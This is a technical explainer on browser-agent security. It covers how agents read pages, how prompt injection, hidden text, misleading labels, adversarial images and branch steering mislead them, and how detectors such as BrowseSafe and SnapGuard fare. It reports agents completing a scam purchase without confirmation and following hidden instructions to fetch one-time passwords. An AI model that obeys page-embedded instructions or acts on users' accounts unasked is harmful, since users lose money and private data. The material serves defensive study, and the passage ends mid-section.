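# Browser-agent security: page evidence, content provenance and consistency with the user's request

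## What a browser agent reads and does

A browser agent is a language model, with the code around it, that reads web pages and operates a browser for a user. The user types a request in ordinary words, and the agent opens pages, clicks, fills in forms and sometimes pays. Some agents are built into a browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, while others, such as the open-source framework Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. Agents often work in accounts the user is already logged in to, so an action based on a misleading page can cost money or expose private mail. Much of browser-agent security is therefore about telling whether the page content behind an action deserved trust.

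In August 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a test by Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams. For Guardio's report *Scamlexity*, researchers had the AI site builder Lovable generate a fake Walmart shop from one prompt. They opened the shop in Comet and typed "Buy me an Apple Watch". Comet scanned the site's HTML (the markup in which web pages arrive), found the right buttons and put a watch in the cart. In some runs it then filled in the saved address and credit card and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist active in Comet, did not stop the page. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* lists an odd-looking logo and the web address among the clues that the shop was fake.

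Guardio ran the test several times, and Comet sometimes refused or handed the checkout to the user. Guardio does not report the number of runs, so the test shows that such a purchase could happen in 2025, but not how often. In a trial for iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, Comet filled a cart but would not check out with payment details. Both findings can be true if Comet's behavior varied between runs, as it did in Guardio's test.

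### The loop of observing, deciding and acting

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for what every browser agent does. At step *t*, the page is in state *s<sub>t</sub>*. The agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* = *O*(*s<sub>t</sub>*), where *O* is the process that turns the live page into something a model can read. The model selects an action *a<sub>t</sub>* based on *o<sub>t</sub>* and the user's goal *g*. That action changes the page, the agent observes the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task, gets stuck or decides to stop.

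The model thus works from a copy of the page, and its action is carried out on the live page, usually seconds later. Past observations would soon exceed the model's input limit, so agents commonly keep only the latest one and the model's own earlier responses, as Ishmam and Marino (2026) explain in *TimeWarp*, their benchmark of agents on redesigned websites. A price or web address from four pages back is then available only if the model included it in a response.

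The harness, the code around the model, observes the browser and acts on it. In the loop that Google documents for its computer-use models, the model proposes an action with coordinates on a standard scale. The developer's code converts these to the real window size, performs the action through an automation tool, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. An internal safety system may mark the proposed action as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation. Because the model doesn't control the browser directly, ordinary code can block an action after the model proposes it.

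The damage a wrong action can do depends on where the agent runs. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi et al., 2025) compares three arrangements. An agent installed as a browser extension shares the user's open tabs and logged-in sessions and, with permission, local files. An agent that launches a fresh browser on the user's machine starts logged out but can still reach the file system. A remote agent in a sandbox starts without access to the user's logged-in sessions or local files, although some let the user log in during a task and keep that access for later sessions.

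### One button in three views

When a browser loads a page, it turns the HTML into the DOM (Document Object Model), a live tree of the page's elements that scripts can read and change. A harness can give the model text from the DOM, or it can send the accessibility tree or a screenshot instead. The accessibility tree is a reduced tree of roles and names that browsers build for screen readers and other assistive technology. The table shows one "Submit" button in each of these forms. Its middle row comes from *Interaction*, part of the documentation for Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool. The numbering in the DOM row resembles Browser Use output reproduced in *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of agents working in Salesforce software.

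| View | What the model receives | How the model asks for a click |
|---|---|---|
| DOM text | `[6] <button type="submit">Submit</button>` | `click [6]` |
| Accessibility tree | `button "Submit" [ref=e12]` | `browser_click { ref: "e12" }` |
| Screenshot | A coloured rectangle with the word "Submit" on it | A click at a point, say 640 pixels across and 410 down |

On real pages, the accessibility tree can be much shorter than the HTML, although the two hardly differ for a single button. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", which takes more than 100 lines of HTML but two lines of accessibility tree. This reduction depends on the site's developers labelling their controls properly, and many have not.

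Each view also contains clues that the others lack. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for web developers, Kulikowski and More explain that the DOM's nesting shows which product a "Buy Now" button belongs to. A screenshot does not show where a button leads, but it does show size, colour and position, which make a large "Delete" button look more serious than a small "Help" link. Kulikowski and More say that modern agents combine views for this reason.

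Products differ in which view of a page they rely on most, and outsiders often have to guess. Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* describes the accessibility tree as the primary data model for agents. Vardanyan, who runs a browser-agent company, tested OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025 and found that it seemed to rely on screenshots, because it struggled for minutes to select the right day in a small calendar. OpenAI has not disclosed how Atlas works internally, so this is an inference.

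### Who puts a page together

A shop's page usually combines content from several sources. The shop's server sends the first-party markup, including the product description, the price and the cart. That markup then loads material from third parties, which appear on 92% of pages, according to a figure cited in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026). Some of this material comes as scripts that show, for instance, advertisements or a booking tool. Some comes in frames, which are separate documents embedded in the page, such as a payment company's form.

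Browsers assign trust by origin, which is the scheme, host and port a document came from, as in `https://shop.example:443`. A frame keeps its own origin, but a third-party script that the shop loads directly runs inside the shop's document, and the browser attributes whatever the script writes there to the shop.

The same-origin policy stops one origin's scripts from reading or acting on another origin's content. An advertisement in its own frame cannot read the card number in the payment frame, and a shop open in one tab cannot read the bank account open in another. Browsers reinforce this boundary with site isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes. The policy does not check whether a site is honest, so the browser protected Guardio's fake shop from other sites just as it would have protected Walmart.

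A browser agent weakens the browser's separation of origins because the harness flattens the page into one text or one image, where the site's checkout button and a third party's advertisement appear together. The text can keep some trace of the frames. For example, in the format that Playwright's *Snapshots* describes, an element in the first frame gets a reference such as `f1e12` instead of `e12`. But the prefix does not identify the frame's owner, and text that a third-party script wrote into the main document gets no prefix. The agent can also read a page on one origin and type what it found into a page on another, which no script could do.

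Iqbal adds that web security depends on a person being behind each action. Browsers wait for a real click before opening a pop-up, ask the user before letting a site use the camera, and display the site's origin in the address bar. When an agent does the shopping, the user may not be looking at the address bar.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text or images in content the agent reads that the model follows as if they were the user's instructions. The term dates from 2022. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. This is *indirect* prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only has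 to write something it will later process. Any page a browser agent opens could contain such a line.

David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart whatever the data contains. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the user's request and the page's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Iqbal notes that the usual protection against malicious scripts, which is to strip executable code from what strangers submit to a website, does not help either, because an injected instruction is plain prose.

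David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's account of a mishap at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which it was using.

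A browser agent is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. It holds the user's logins and saved card, and it reads text from anyone who can put words on a page. Hardy proposed giving the compiler a single token for each file that both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it, so that a user's output can go only where that user could have written. David C argues from how language models work that they probably have no comparable remedy. He calls them "inherently confusable" and recommends that designers limit what a fooled model can do.

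### Four questions about a page

Guardio built the fake shop as an ordinary scam with no prompt injection, so even a perfect defence against injected instructions would have let the purchase through. Judging a page therefore takes more than searching for hostile text. Four questions cover most of what needs checking: whether the agent's view matched the page, whether the page stayed the same until the action took effect, who wrote the content the agent acted on, and whether the page and the action fit the user's request.

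In Guardio's account, Comet read the site's HTML, and the watch, the cart and the checkout form were all where they appeared to be. A screenshot would have shown the same shop. Guardio describes no change to the page between Comet's reading it and clicking. A record of who wrote each element would have been accurate but useless, because one party was behind the whole site and every element would have been traced to the shop's own origin.

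The agent's action matched the literal request, since the user asked for an Apple Watch and the agent ordered one. The instruction did not mention Walmart because the user in this scenario was already on the page, perhaps through an advertisement or a spam email, and thought it was Walmart's. The fault was that the page's branding did not match its web address. To notice this, the agent needed information from outside the page, namely the address of Walmart's real shop. The purchase therefore had intention consistency (the action stayed within the request) but lacked environment consistency (the page's claims did not agree with what the user or agent could have known).

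### Four attackers

How much each of these questions helps depends on the attacker. The owner of a malicious site has the most control over what the agent sees. Jiang and colleagues assume such an attacker, who chooses the page's content, scripts, timing and server responses but cannot tamper with the agent or its model. Guardio's researchers also acted as this kind of attacker, with far less effort.

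Iqbal considers a third party who controls only a piece of a page on an honest site, such as an advertisement or an embedded form, and whose attack needs the agent to work. The second condition narrows the range of attackers, because a hostile script running in a shop's own document can already press the shop's buttons, and its author gains little by fooling an agent. An advertiser confined to a frame gains a great deal, since the agent can click parts of the page that the advertiser's code can't reach.

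Users can attack an agent through an honest site by posting a review or forum comment, without needing code or a contract with the site's owner. Shapira and colleagues planted such text for four agents, including OpenAI's Operator and Browser Use, and report success rates of 80% to 100% across different harmful actions. They worded the text as help with the user's task, which made it look less like an attack. Such posts are also hard for any origin-based defence to handle, because the site's own server delivers them. Iqbal's system, for example, trusts whatever the first party's server sends, so it would treat a stranger's review as the shop's own text.

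The last attacker is a malicious browser extension, an add-on that the user installs. With the right permissions, an extension can read and rewrite the DOM of the pages the user visits, so a malicious one could change a price or a payee after an honest site had delivered the page correctly. Because the browser draws the screen from the DOM, the false value would appear in both the text view and the screenshot. Iqbal assumes an uncompromised browser, and Jiang and colleagues rule out tampering with the software on the user's machine, so neither defence is designed to withstand this attacker.

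## What a DOM snapshot can and cannot show

A DOM snapshot is a copy of the DOM, or of text derived from it, taken at one moment. Whether it matches the page depends largely on how the harness makes it. Real pages are large. Iqbal counted 3,355 elements with visible markup on the IMDb homepage. A harness that sends text to the model therefore usually cuts the page down first, and each cut can remove something that matters for security.

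### From the live page to the prompt

The harness first has to choose what to copy. The HTML file the server sent is a poor record, because scripts add and change elements after it arrives. In a 2026 report on injections found on live websites, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes a page whose script decoded an instruction in the browser and wrote it into the DOM. A scanner that read only the original file would have missed the instruction.

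A copy of the live DOM includes such additions, but it covers only one document. Frames from other origins run in separate processes, so the harness has to connect to each one and merge the results. Otherwise, an embedded payment form, for example, appears in the snapshot only as an empty frame element. Iqbal's crawler merged frames this way on 1,270 homepages and captured 15,854 of their 15,968 cross-origin frames.

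The next step is pruning, which usually removes scripts, style rules and comments first, then the containers that only arrange other elements. Without the scripts, the snapshot lacks the code that determines what a button does. Removing the containers can also leave ten identical "Buy Now" buttons in a row with nothing to connect each one to its product.

The harness then gives each remaining control a short label. Many buttons contain only an icon, so the label can't always come from the button's own text. The search button on the Sam's Club website, for example, has the word "Search" only in its `aria-label`, an attribute that names an element for assistive technology. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) explains that harnesses therefore also take labels from `aria-label`, `title` and `placeholder` attributes. Once the harness has merged these sources into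 one label, the model may be unable to tell whether a person could see the words.

The harness also numbers the controls so that the model can specify which one to click. The numbers apply to only one snapshot, so the same number may refer to a different control in the next.

Finally, the harness joins the pieces into one text and puts it in the model's prompt, which can reassemble an attack. Unit 42 found attackers who split a command across several elements, so that a filter checking each element separately misses it but the model receives the whole command. Models also seem easier to mislead when the text loses the page's structure. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections already present on the web, found that smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when they received plain text, and less often when the format kept the structure.

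The position of the page text in the prompt may matter too. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) examined Browser Use's code and found that it put the page's HTML at the end of the prompt, where text tends to influence language models more than it does in the middle. The prompt at that time contained no warning about hostile page content.

### What the structure settles, and what is missing

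A full snapshot is good evidence of a page's structure. It contains each link's address, the address each form sends its data to, the names and values of the form's fields, and each frame's address. Irshad and colleagues build their defence on this information because a button can have any label, but the form's markup determines where the data goes.

A DOM snapshot is most reliable for plain links and forms. A script can respond to a click by opening a different address or changing the form just before the browser sends it, and the element's markup may not show this. Custom elements pose the same problem for Iqbal's system, because sites invent their tags and define their behaviour in scripts. The system does not act on these elements unless the page declares a role, such as `role="button"`, so it skips some working controls.

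Some content is missing from the DOM. If a shop publishes its returns policy as an image, the DOM contains the image's address and perhaps an `alt` description, but not the policy. Similarly, the DOM can contain a canvas, an area where scripts draw pixels directly, but not the text drawn on it. Shapira and colleagues warn that agents relying only on the DOM can misread pages for this reason. The same limitation protects these agents from instructions drawn on a canvas, which Unit 42 found on one live page, unless another tool converts the picture to text.

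A DOM snapshot can also miss content inside shadow roots. A shadow root is a separate tree attached to an element, where a component such as a date picker can keep its parts. If the root is closed, ordinary page scripts cannot reach into it, and a harness that collects the page with such a script finds an empty element. The browser's debugging interface can still read the contents, so whether the snapshot includes them depends on how the harness collects the page. Iqbal's record of page changes does not yet cover shadow roots, open or closed. The DOM also does not record who wrote an element, and finding that out takes separate instrumentation.

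### A button with two names

The snapshot can also contain a label that misdescribes the control. Suppose that a pop-up on a news site contains this form:

```html
<form action="/subscribe" method="post">
  <input type="hidden" name="plan" value="annual">
  <button type="submit" aria-label="No thanks">Start free trial</button>
</form>
```

The browser uses the `aria-label` as the button's accessible name instead of the text inside the button, so the agent sees a different label depending on where it gets its information.

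| Where the agent looks | What it finds |
|---|---|
| The screen | A button with the words "Start free trial" |
| DOM text that keeps only element text | `[14] <button>Start free trial</button>` |
| Accessibility tree | `button "No thanks"` |
| The form's markup | A submission to `/subscribe` with `plan=annual` |

An agent using the accessibility tree to close the pop-up will choose "No thanks" and start a subscription. The model reasons correctly from a false label, without any injected instruction. Only the markup shows that the form is for an annual plan, so a person looking at the screen would miss it too.

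A developer could produce this mismatch by copying a button and forgetting to update its label. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require a control's accessible name to include its visible text, so a harness could compare the two and stop when they differ. That check doesn't work on an icon button like the one at Sam's Club, because it has no visible text.

Other attributes can mislead in the same way. A `placeholder` can label a field as a discount code while the page submits the value as a card number, and an image's `alt` text can describe an advertisement as a notice from the site. Irshad and colleagues point out that a safety check or confirmation dialog that repeats such a label also repeats the attacker's description of the action. Attackers can also put whole instructions in these attributes, since the harness copies the attribute text into the prompt.

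### Text that no person sees

A page can contain text that reaches the model but never appears on the screen. Brave, which makes a competing browser, tested this on Comet in 2025 using white text on a white background and HTML comments. Vardanyan recounts that Comet, asked only to summarise the page, followed the hidden instructions and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

Unit 42's report gives figures for how attackers deliver such instructions on live websites.

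| Delivery method | Share | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Visible plain text | 37.8% | The instruction is part of the page's readable text, sometimes in the footer |
| HTML attributes | 19.8% | The instruction is the value of an attribute that browsers do not display |
| CSS suppression | 16.9% | Style rules stop the browser from displaying the element |
| Zero size | 6.5% | The text or its container shrinks to nothing |
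| Camouflage | 4.9% | The text has the same colour as its background |
| Off-screen position | 3.5% | The text sits far outside the window |
| Other | 10.6% | |

The text description of Unit 42's chart lists attributes at 18.6%, but the body of the report gives 19.8%, and the shares add up to 100% only with the higher figure. An agent that relied on the description would repeat the lower one. About half of the injections hid their text from ordinary visitors, whichever figure is used.

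These shares describe what Unit 42 detected and don't measure how often the attacks worked. They also cover injections aimed at any AI system, including tools that screen job applicants or copy website text. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output. A few pages targeted payments. One used CSS suppression to hide an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another hid an instruction to order running shoes by positioning it off-screen. A scam advertisement contained 24 injection attempts aimed at an AI ad reviewer, although Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed reviewer.

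### Why visibility filters fail in both directions

The harness can try to keep only what a person could see. Before copying an element, it can check the element's computed style and position on the page, then drop it if it has no size, is fully transparent or is hidden by a style rule.

Such a filter removes a good part of what Unit 42 found, but several methods get past a simple version. Camouflaged text has a normal size and position, so the filter has to compare its colour with the background, which may be a photograph. Off-screen text resembles the lower part of a long page, which is also outside the window until the user scrolls. An `aria-label` has no position of its own and passes through the filter with the visible button it belongs to.

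Filtering also removes information the agent needs. Web forms normally include hidden inputs, which often hold an order number or a token that protects against forged requests. These inputs do not appear on the screen or in the accessibility tree, but the browser submits them with the rest of the form. In the pop-up above, a visibility filter would remove the only field that reveals the annual plan. Iqbal's system therefore keeps hidden inputs in its record of the page. A harness can withhold them from the model and still let ordinary code inspect them before a submission, which avoids having to choose between the two risks.

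The larger problem is visible hostile text. Even a perfect filter for hidden text would leave the 37.8% of Unit 42's injections that are visible. For example, a site impersonating a popular betting company had a footer that promoted the site as the only trusted source. Shapira and colleagues also planted reviews and comments that anyone could read.

Visible text can differ from the characters in the DOM. Attackers insert zero-width characters or replace Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same, so a person sees an ordinary word but a keyword filter finds no match.

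A harness also cannot simply block text addressed to AI systems. Unit 42's report opens with a request that AI agents treat the page as educational and ignore the commands it quotes. A defence has to assess the text's purpose to distinguish that request from an attack.

### BrowseSafe and the detection of injections in HTML

Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make that judgement in *BrowseSafe*. The team came from Purdue University and Perplexity, which makes Comet. Their benchmark, BrowseSafe-Bench, has 14,719 pages (11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing), built from anonymised material that a production browser agent had read.

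The researchers put injections in nine kinds of location. Five are hidden, including comments, hidden form fields and data attributes. For the other four, a language model rewrote a visible paragraph, list item, table cell or footer so that the injected instruction matched the page's subject. Harmless pages also contain comments, hidden fields and data attributes, so a detector cannot score well by treating everything hidden as an attack.

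The detector is one part of a larger defence, which treats all output from the agent's tools as untrusted, preprocesses the page, and intervenes when the detector raises an alarm. Zhang and colleagues score detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks caught). BrowseSafe reached 90.4%, compared with 86.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.5% for GPT-5, both with medium reasoning. PromptGuard-2, a family of much smaller detectors, reached at most 36%. BrowseSafe was trained on pages produced by the same process as the test pages, which gave it an advantage.

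The dataset card for Perplexity's *BrowseSafe-Bench* breaks the score down into 97.8% precision and 84.1% recall, so the detector missed about one attack in six. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* gives a detection rate of 91%, which is close to the card's balanced accuracy of 91.2%. Balanced accuracy averages the detector's accuracy on hostile and harmless pages, and here it is higher than the share of attacks caught. Combined with the recall, it implies that BrowseSafe raised a false alarm on roughly 1.7% of harmless pages.

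Researchers at the security company Lasso later attacked the detector. Underhill (2026), in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, reports that they reached a 36% bypass rate within hours, partly by encoding injections in forms such as Base64, which a capable model can decode. Lasso chose its attacks to get past the detector, so this rate is not directly comparable to the benchmark's miss rate of about 16%.

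*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, relies mostly on real attacks. Of its 38,675 pages with injections, 32,187 use text that a deployed agent had encountered on the web between September 2025 and September 2026. Each page has a copy without the injection, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by learning the topics or layouts that attackers favour. The team also converted every page into several formats and checked that the injection survived in each.

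The paper's new text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, did best on HTML, with an F1 of 98.3% and false alarms on 1.35% of harmless pages. Its F1 was 93.0% on the accessibility tree, with 5.8% false alarms, and 93.3% on Markdown, a simplified text format, with 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model in the test, had an F1 of 91.6% on HTML but flagged 14.3% of the harmless pages. A model may also notice different attacks in different formats. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text formats counted. Combining alarms this way can also raise the false-alarm rate, but cannot lower it.

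How Chen and colleagues collected their pages limits what we can conclude from the scores. They considered a page only if the deployed agent's existing classifier or one of 25 text patterns flagged it, so attacks that both missed are absent. Encoded injections appear on 17 of the 38,675 pages. They may be rare on the web, or the collection process may have missed them, as BrowseSafe missed some of Lasso's. Chen and colleagues also required each injection to appear in every format, including a screenshot, which makes the collection a weak test of text that exists only in the DOM.

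False alarms matter more in daily use than in a balanced test, because most pages are harmless. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, a detector with BrowseSafe's error rates would raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught. The production data fits this pattern. The deployed agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, but Chen and colleagues confirmed injections on only 58,036 after removing duplicates and having three models vote on every candidate. Even if the classifier flagged all of those, no more than about one alarm in nine was confirmed.

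## What a screenshot can show, and what checking it against the DOM adds

A screenshot records the pixels in one viewport (the part of a page visible in the browser window) at one moment. It is the best evidence of what a person looking at the page could have seen. For example, a screenshot of the pop-up with the misleading `aria-label` shows the wording a person would read on the button.

A screenshot also captures text in images and on canvases that a DOM snapshot misses. *PP3D* (King, Ozen and colleagues, 2025) describes scam pages that put key phrases in images and canvases to keep them out of the HTML, and that use custom fonts to make meaningless characters look like ordinary words. The words still appear in a screenshot, because the scam depends on people reading them.

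### What the picture leaves out

A screenshot of a button does not show the address the button leads to, the hidden fields its form will submit, or the origin of the frame around it. If the harness captures only the viewport, the page's address is missing too, because the address bar is part of the browser's interface rather than the page. The harness can get the address from the browser and give it to the model as text. A computer-use agent, which operates a whole desktop through screenshots, receives the address bar in the image and has to read it correctly.

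A screenshot shows only the visible part of the page, so one that includes a checkout button may omit the renewal terms further down until the agent scrolls. A page's DOM can also change without changing the screenshot. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a DOM alteration that left the screenshots before and after identical.

A screenshot also does not mark which dialogs come from the browser and which are drawn by the page. The browser displays its own requests for permission to send notifications or use the camera, and a page can draw a convincing copy. King and colleagues note that the real notification prompt appears outside the viewport, so a screenshot of only the page leaves it out. A desktop screenshot can include both the real prompt and the copy, but the model then has to tell them apart by appearance. Position helps a little because a page cannot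 normally draw over the browser's toolbar, but it can draw an entire fake window, including a toolbar, inside its own area.

### Text too faint for a person

Brave's researchers published a second attack on Comet in October 2025. It exploited a feature that lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask a question about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe using faint light blue text on a yellow background to hide instructions in an image, directing the model to misuse the browser's tools. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question.

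Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. They give no success rate, and the user had to take the screenshot, so the attack does not show how often an agent that takes its own screenshots would follow faint text. But it does show a gap in the visibility filters that harnesses apply to the DOM. The text was part of an image, so a filter that compares text and background colours would have found no text to check.

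*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related technique that hides instructions in an image so that they become visible only after software shrinks it. A person who inspects the full-size image would find nothing wrong with it.

### Pop-ups that look ordinary

An attack can also work without a visible harmful instruction. In Zhang and colleagues' AdaptiveVPI benchmark, the attacks are pop-ups that resemble everyday requests for visitors to prove they are human, sign in again or grant a permission. Each pop-up has one button, which leads to a file download, a fake sign-in form or a page requesting access.

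The researchers can pair any pop-up with any of these destinations, so a pop-up's appearance does not reveal what a click will do. That depends on the button's address, which is in the HTML but not in the screenshot. An attacker needs only an advertising slot or another way to place an overlay on a legitimate page.

### Pixels tuned to a model

Small changes to an image can alter a vision model's output even when they mean nothing to a person. An attacker who has the model's weights can choose an output and calculate how changing each pixel would affect the probability of that output. A program then adjusts the pixels and repeats the calculation many times. The attacker may need to control only a small part of the page. *AgentHijack* (2026), for example, assumes control of a single image region.

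In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) optimised a banner at the top of a page from drugs.com, a medicines website. They ran 2,000 rounds against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained to operate interfaces. The model's task was to find the site's natural products database. Shown the altered banner, the model chose a link to a particular drug and justified this by calling the drug a natural product.

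The researchers added random noise during the optimisation, especially around the desktop clock, so that small differences in the screenshot would not break the attack. They demonstrated the attack on one page and one model, and did not report a success rate. It would be harder for an attacker without the model's weights. Foerster and colleagues cite earlier research in which images optimised against one vision model rarely worked on another.

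### SnapGuard and the variety of a picture

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, look for two traces of an injection. One is an unusually uniform picture. SnapGuard converts the screenshot to greyscale and measures the gradient at each pixel, which is how sharply the brightness changes there. Its score is the variance of the gradient's size:

*φ*(*x*) = E[‖∇*x*‖²] − (E[‖∇*x*‖])²

Here ∇*x* is the gradient at a pixel of screenshot *x*, and E is the average over all pixels. SnapGuard flags any screenshot that scores below 4,450. Du and colleagues set this threshold so that the score alone would flag no more than 5% of harmless images.

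Suppose the gradient is 200 along edges and 0 elsewhere. If edges cover half the screenshot, the score is 20,000 − 100² = 10,000, and the screenshot passes. If they cover 5%, the score is 2,000 − 10² = 1,900, and SnapGuard raises an alarm. Two harmless examples in the paper score 17,360 and 16,822, while two malicious ones score 457 and 2,672. Because the score measures visual variety, a plain, harmless login page could also fall below the threshold, and an attacker might be able to raise a malicious page above it by adding a busy photograph.

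The other trace is wording that urges someone to act. SnapGuard runs OCR on the original screenshot and on a copy with every pixel brighter than 240, on a scale of 0 to 255, inverted. Light grey text at 235 is hard to read on a white background at 255, but inversion turns the background to 0 and leaves the text at 235. SnapGuard then searches both results for phrases that invite a click, ask for credentials, offer a link or override the user's instructions. Inversion helps only where the background is nearly white. Pure yellow has a brightness of about 226, so SnapGuard would leave a yellow background unchanged, and faint text on it, like Brave's, could remain hard to read.

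Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 hostile and 948 harmless images. SnapGuard caught 66% of the hostile images, averaged over eight kinds of attack, and raised false alarms on 9% of the harmless ones. They also prompted GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to detect the attacks. It caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for SnapGuard.

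| Attack | SnapGuard caught | GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|
| Added HTML elements that ask for private data | 80% | 80% |
| Pop-ups with explicit instructions | 70% | 84% |
| Posts on sites such as Reddit | 71% | 92% |
| Instructions in pop-ups, emails and messages, browser agents | 82% | 89% |
| The same, computer-use agents | 81% | 93% |
| Pixel changes across the page | 53% | 0% |
| Altered product images, image alone | 75% | 4% |
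| Altered product images, full screenshot | 13% | 0% |

GPT-4o did as well or better when the picture contained readable instructions, and SnapGuard did better on altered pixels. But SnapGuard's false-alarm rate was 14% on full screenshots, which agents normally send, so an agent that takes 20 screenshots during a task would trigger about three false alarms. It flagged screenshots with altered product images no more often than harmless ones. Du and colleagues also tested the detector with random noise and different OCR tools, but neither test represents an attacker who knows the threshold and designs a page to pass it.

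### PP3D, a scam detector for people

King and colleagues built PP3D, a browser extension, to warn people about pages that push them into harmful actions, such as installing fake software, calling a fraudulent support line or allowing unwanted notifications. It takes a screenshot every five seconds. One small neural network processes the image, another processes the text that OCR finds in it, and a classifier combines their outputs.

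The researchers trained the classifier on 100,000 harmless screenshots and 19,536 scam screenshots, including altered copies. They set its threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless pages. The classifier detected over 99% of new pages from known scam campaigns and did about as well on campaigns they had left out of training. On 137 screenshots from ten campaigns that they collected months later, it detected 97.8%.

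These rates are much higher than SnapGuard's, but the two detectors detect different things. The scams in PP3D's data rely on conspicuous warnings and offers, and their operators reuse the same designs across many sites, whereas an injection may occupy a small part of an otherwise legitimate page.

PP3D would also miss some threats to browser agents. To save time, it treats the 100,000 most popular domains as safe without analysing their pages. AdaptiveVPI places its pop-ups on copies of pages from Amazon, the BBC and other well-known sites, and PP3D would probably skip the real versions. PP3D is also not designed to catch phishing pages that imitate a brand to collect information, such as Guardio's fake Walmart shop. Its false alarms included a legitimate page that asked visitors to prove they were human, because some notification scams use the same design.

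King and colleagues tested PP3D against an attacker who optimises the pixels and distorts the text that OCR extracts. Detection was 96.8% at the weakest of five attack levels, 56.4% at the fourth and 4.0% at the strongest. The visual changes at the fourth level were only slightly noticeable to a person. After they retrained the model on such examples, it detected at least 98.2% at every level. That result applies to the kinds of distortion used in the retraining, and they describe complete protection against optimised inputs as an open problem.

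Attackers can also adapt by changing a pop-up's wording and appearance rather than individual pixels. In AdaptiveVPI, Zhang and colleagues gave a language model feedback from the defence and had it revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. Against screenshot-only agents, the attacks reached their final goal 91.87% of the time on average across ten defence configurations. The rate may be lower on working websites. Each test page was a picture of a website with a pop-up on top, so the pop-up's button was probably the only control the agent could use.

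### A planner that never sees the screen

Foerster and colleagues limit what a hostile image can change, even if it goes undetected. They adapted CaMeL, an earlier design for text-based agents, to computer use. CaMeL uses separate models to plan actions and read the page.

The planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent observes anything. The program contains questions about the screen, such as where a search box is or whether a login page is open. A separate perception model answers them from the screen. Ordinary code runs the program, stores the answers as variables and never passes them to the planner.

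Page content therefore cannot add a new kind of action to the program. An attacker may write an instruction to open the user's email, but the code running the program cannot follow it if the program has no such step. Foerster and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

The planner has to anticipate every situation the agent might meet. Its programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that did not run on a given attempt. The separation also made the agent less capable. With it, the agent completed 31 of 109 desktop tasks on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed all 109 without it. The paper's headline claim that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance is based on the five-attempt figure.

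### How a fixed plan can still go wrong

A program that branches on what the agent sees gives the page some influence over what happens next. Consider this simplified plan for the drugs.com task:

```text
if the screen shows a cookie notice:
    place = find("the button that accepts cookies")
    click(place)
search this site for "natural products"
```

Suppose an advertisement on the page looks like a cookie notice. The perception model reports a cookie notice and returns the position of the advertisement's button. The program clicks the button, and the browser opens the attacker's website. Every step was in the plan, and the attacker injected no instruction. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because false observations direct the program down a branch that is valid but harmful.

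Cookie notices are a convenient disguise because many websites show them and plans for web tasks usually include a step to close them. The `find` call also applies to whatever is on the screen at the time, so an attacker can put the false notice on a page that the agent reaches later. A general rule about permitted actions doesn't help much, because the same `click` could close a notice or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is under the pointer.

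Stealing money through branch steering is harder than sending the agent to another site. The user's request must already involve a payment, and the agent must be logged in to the service. The attacker must also cause at least two consistent errors, such as one about the recipient field and one about the confirmation button.

### Checking the perception model's answer

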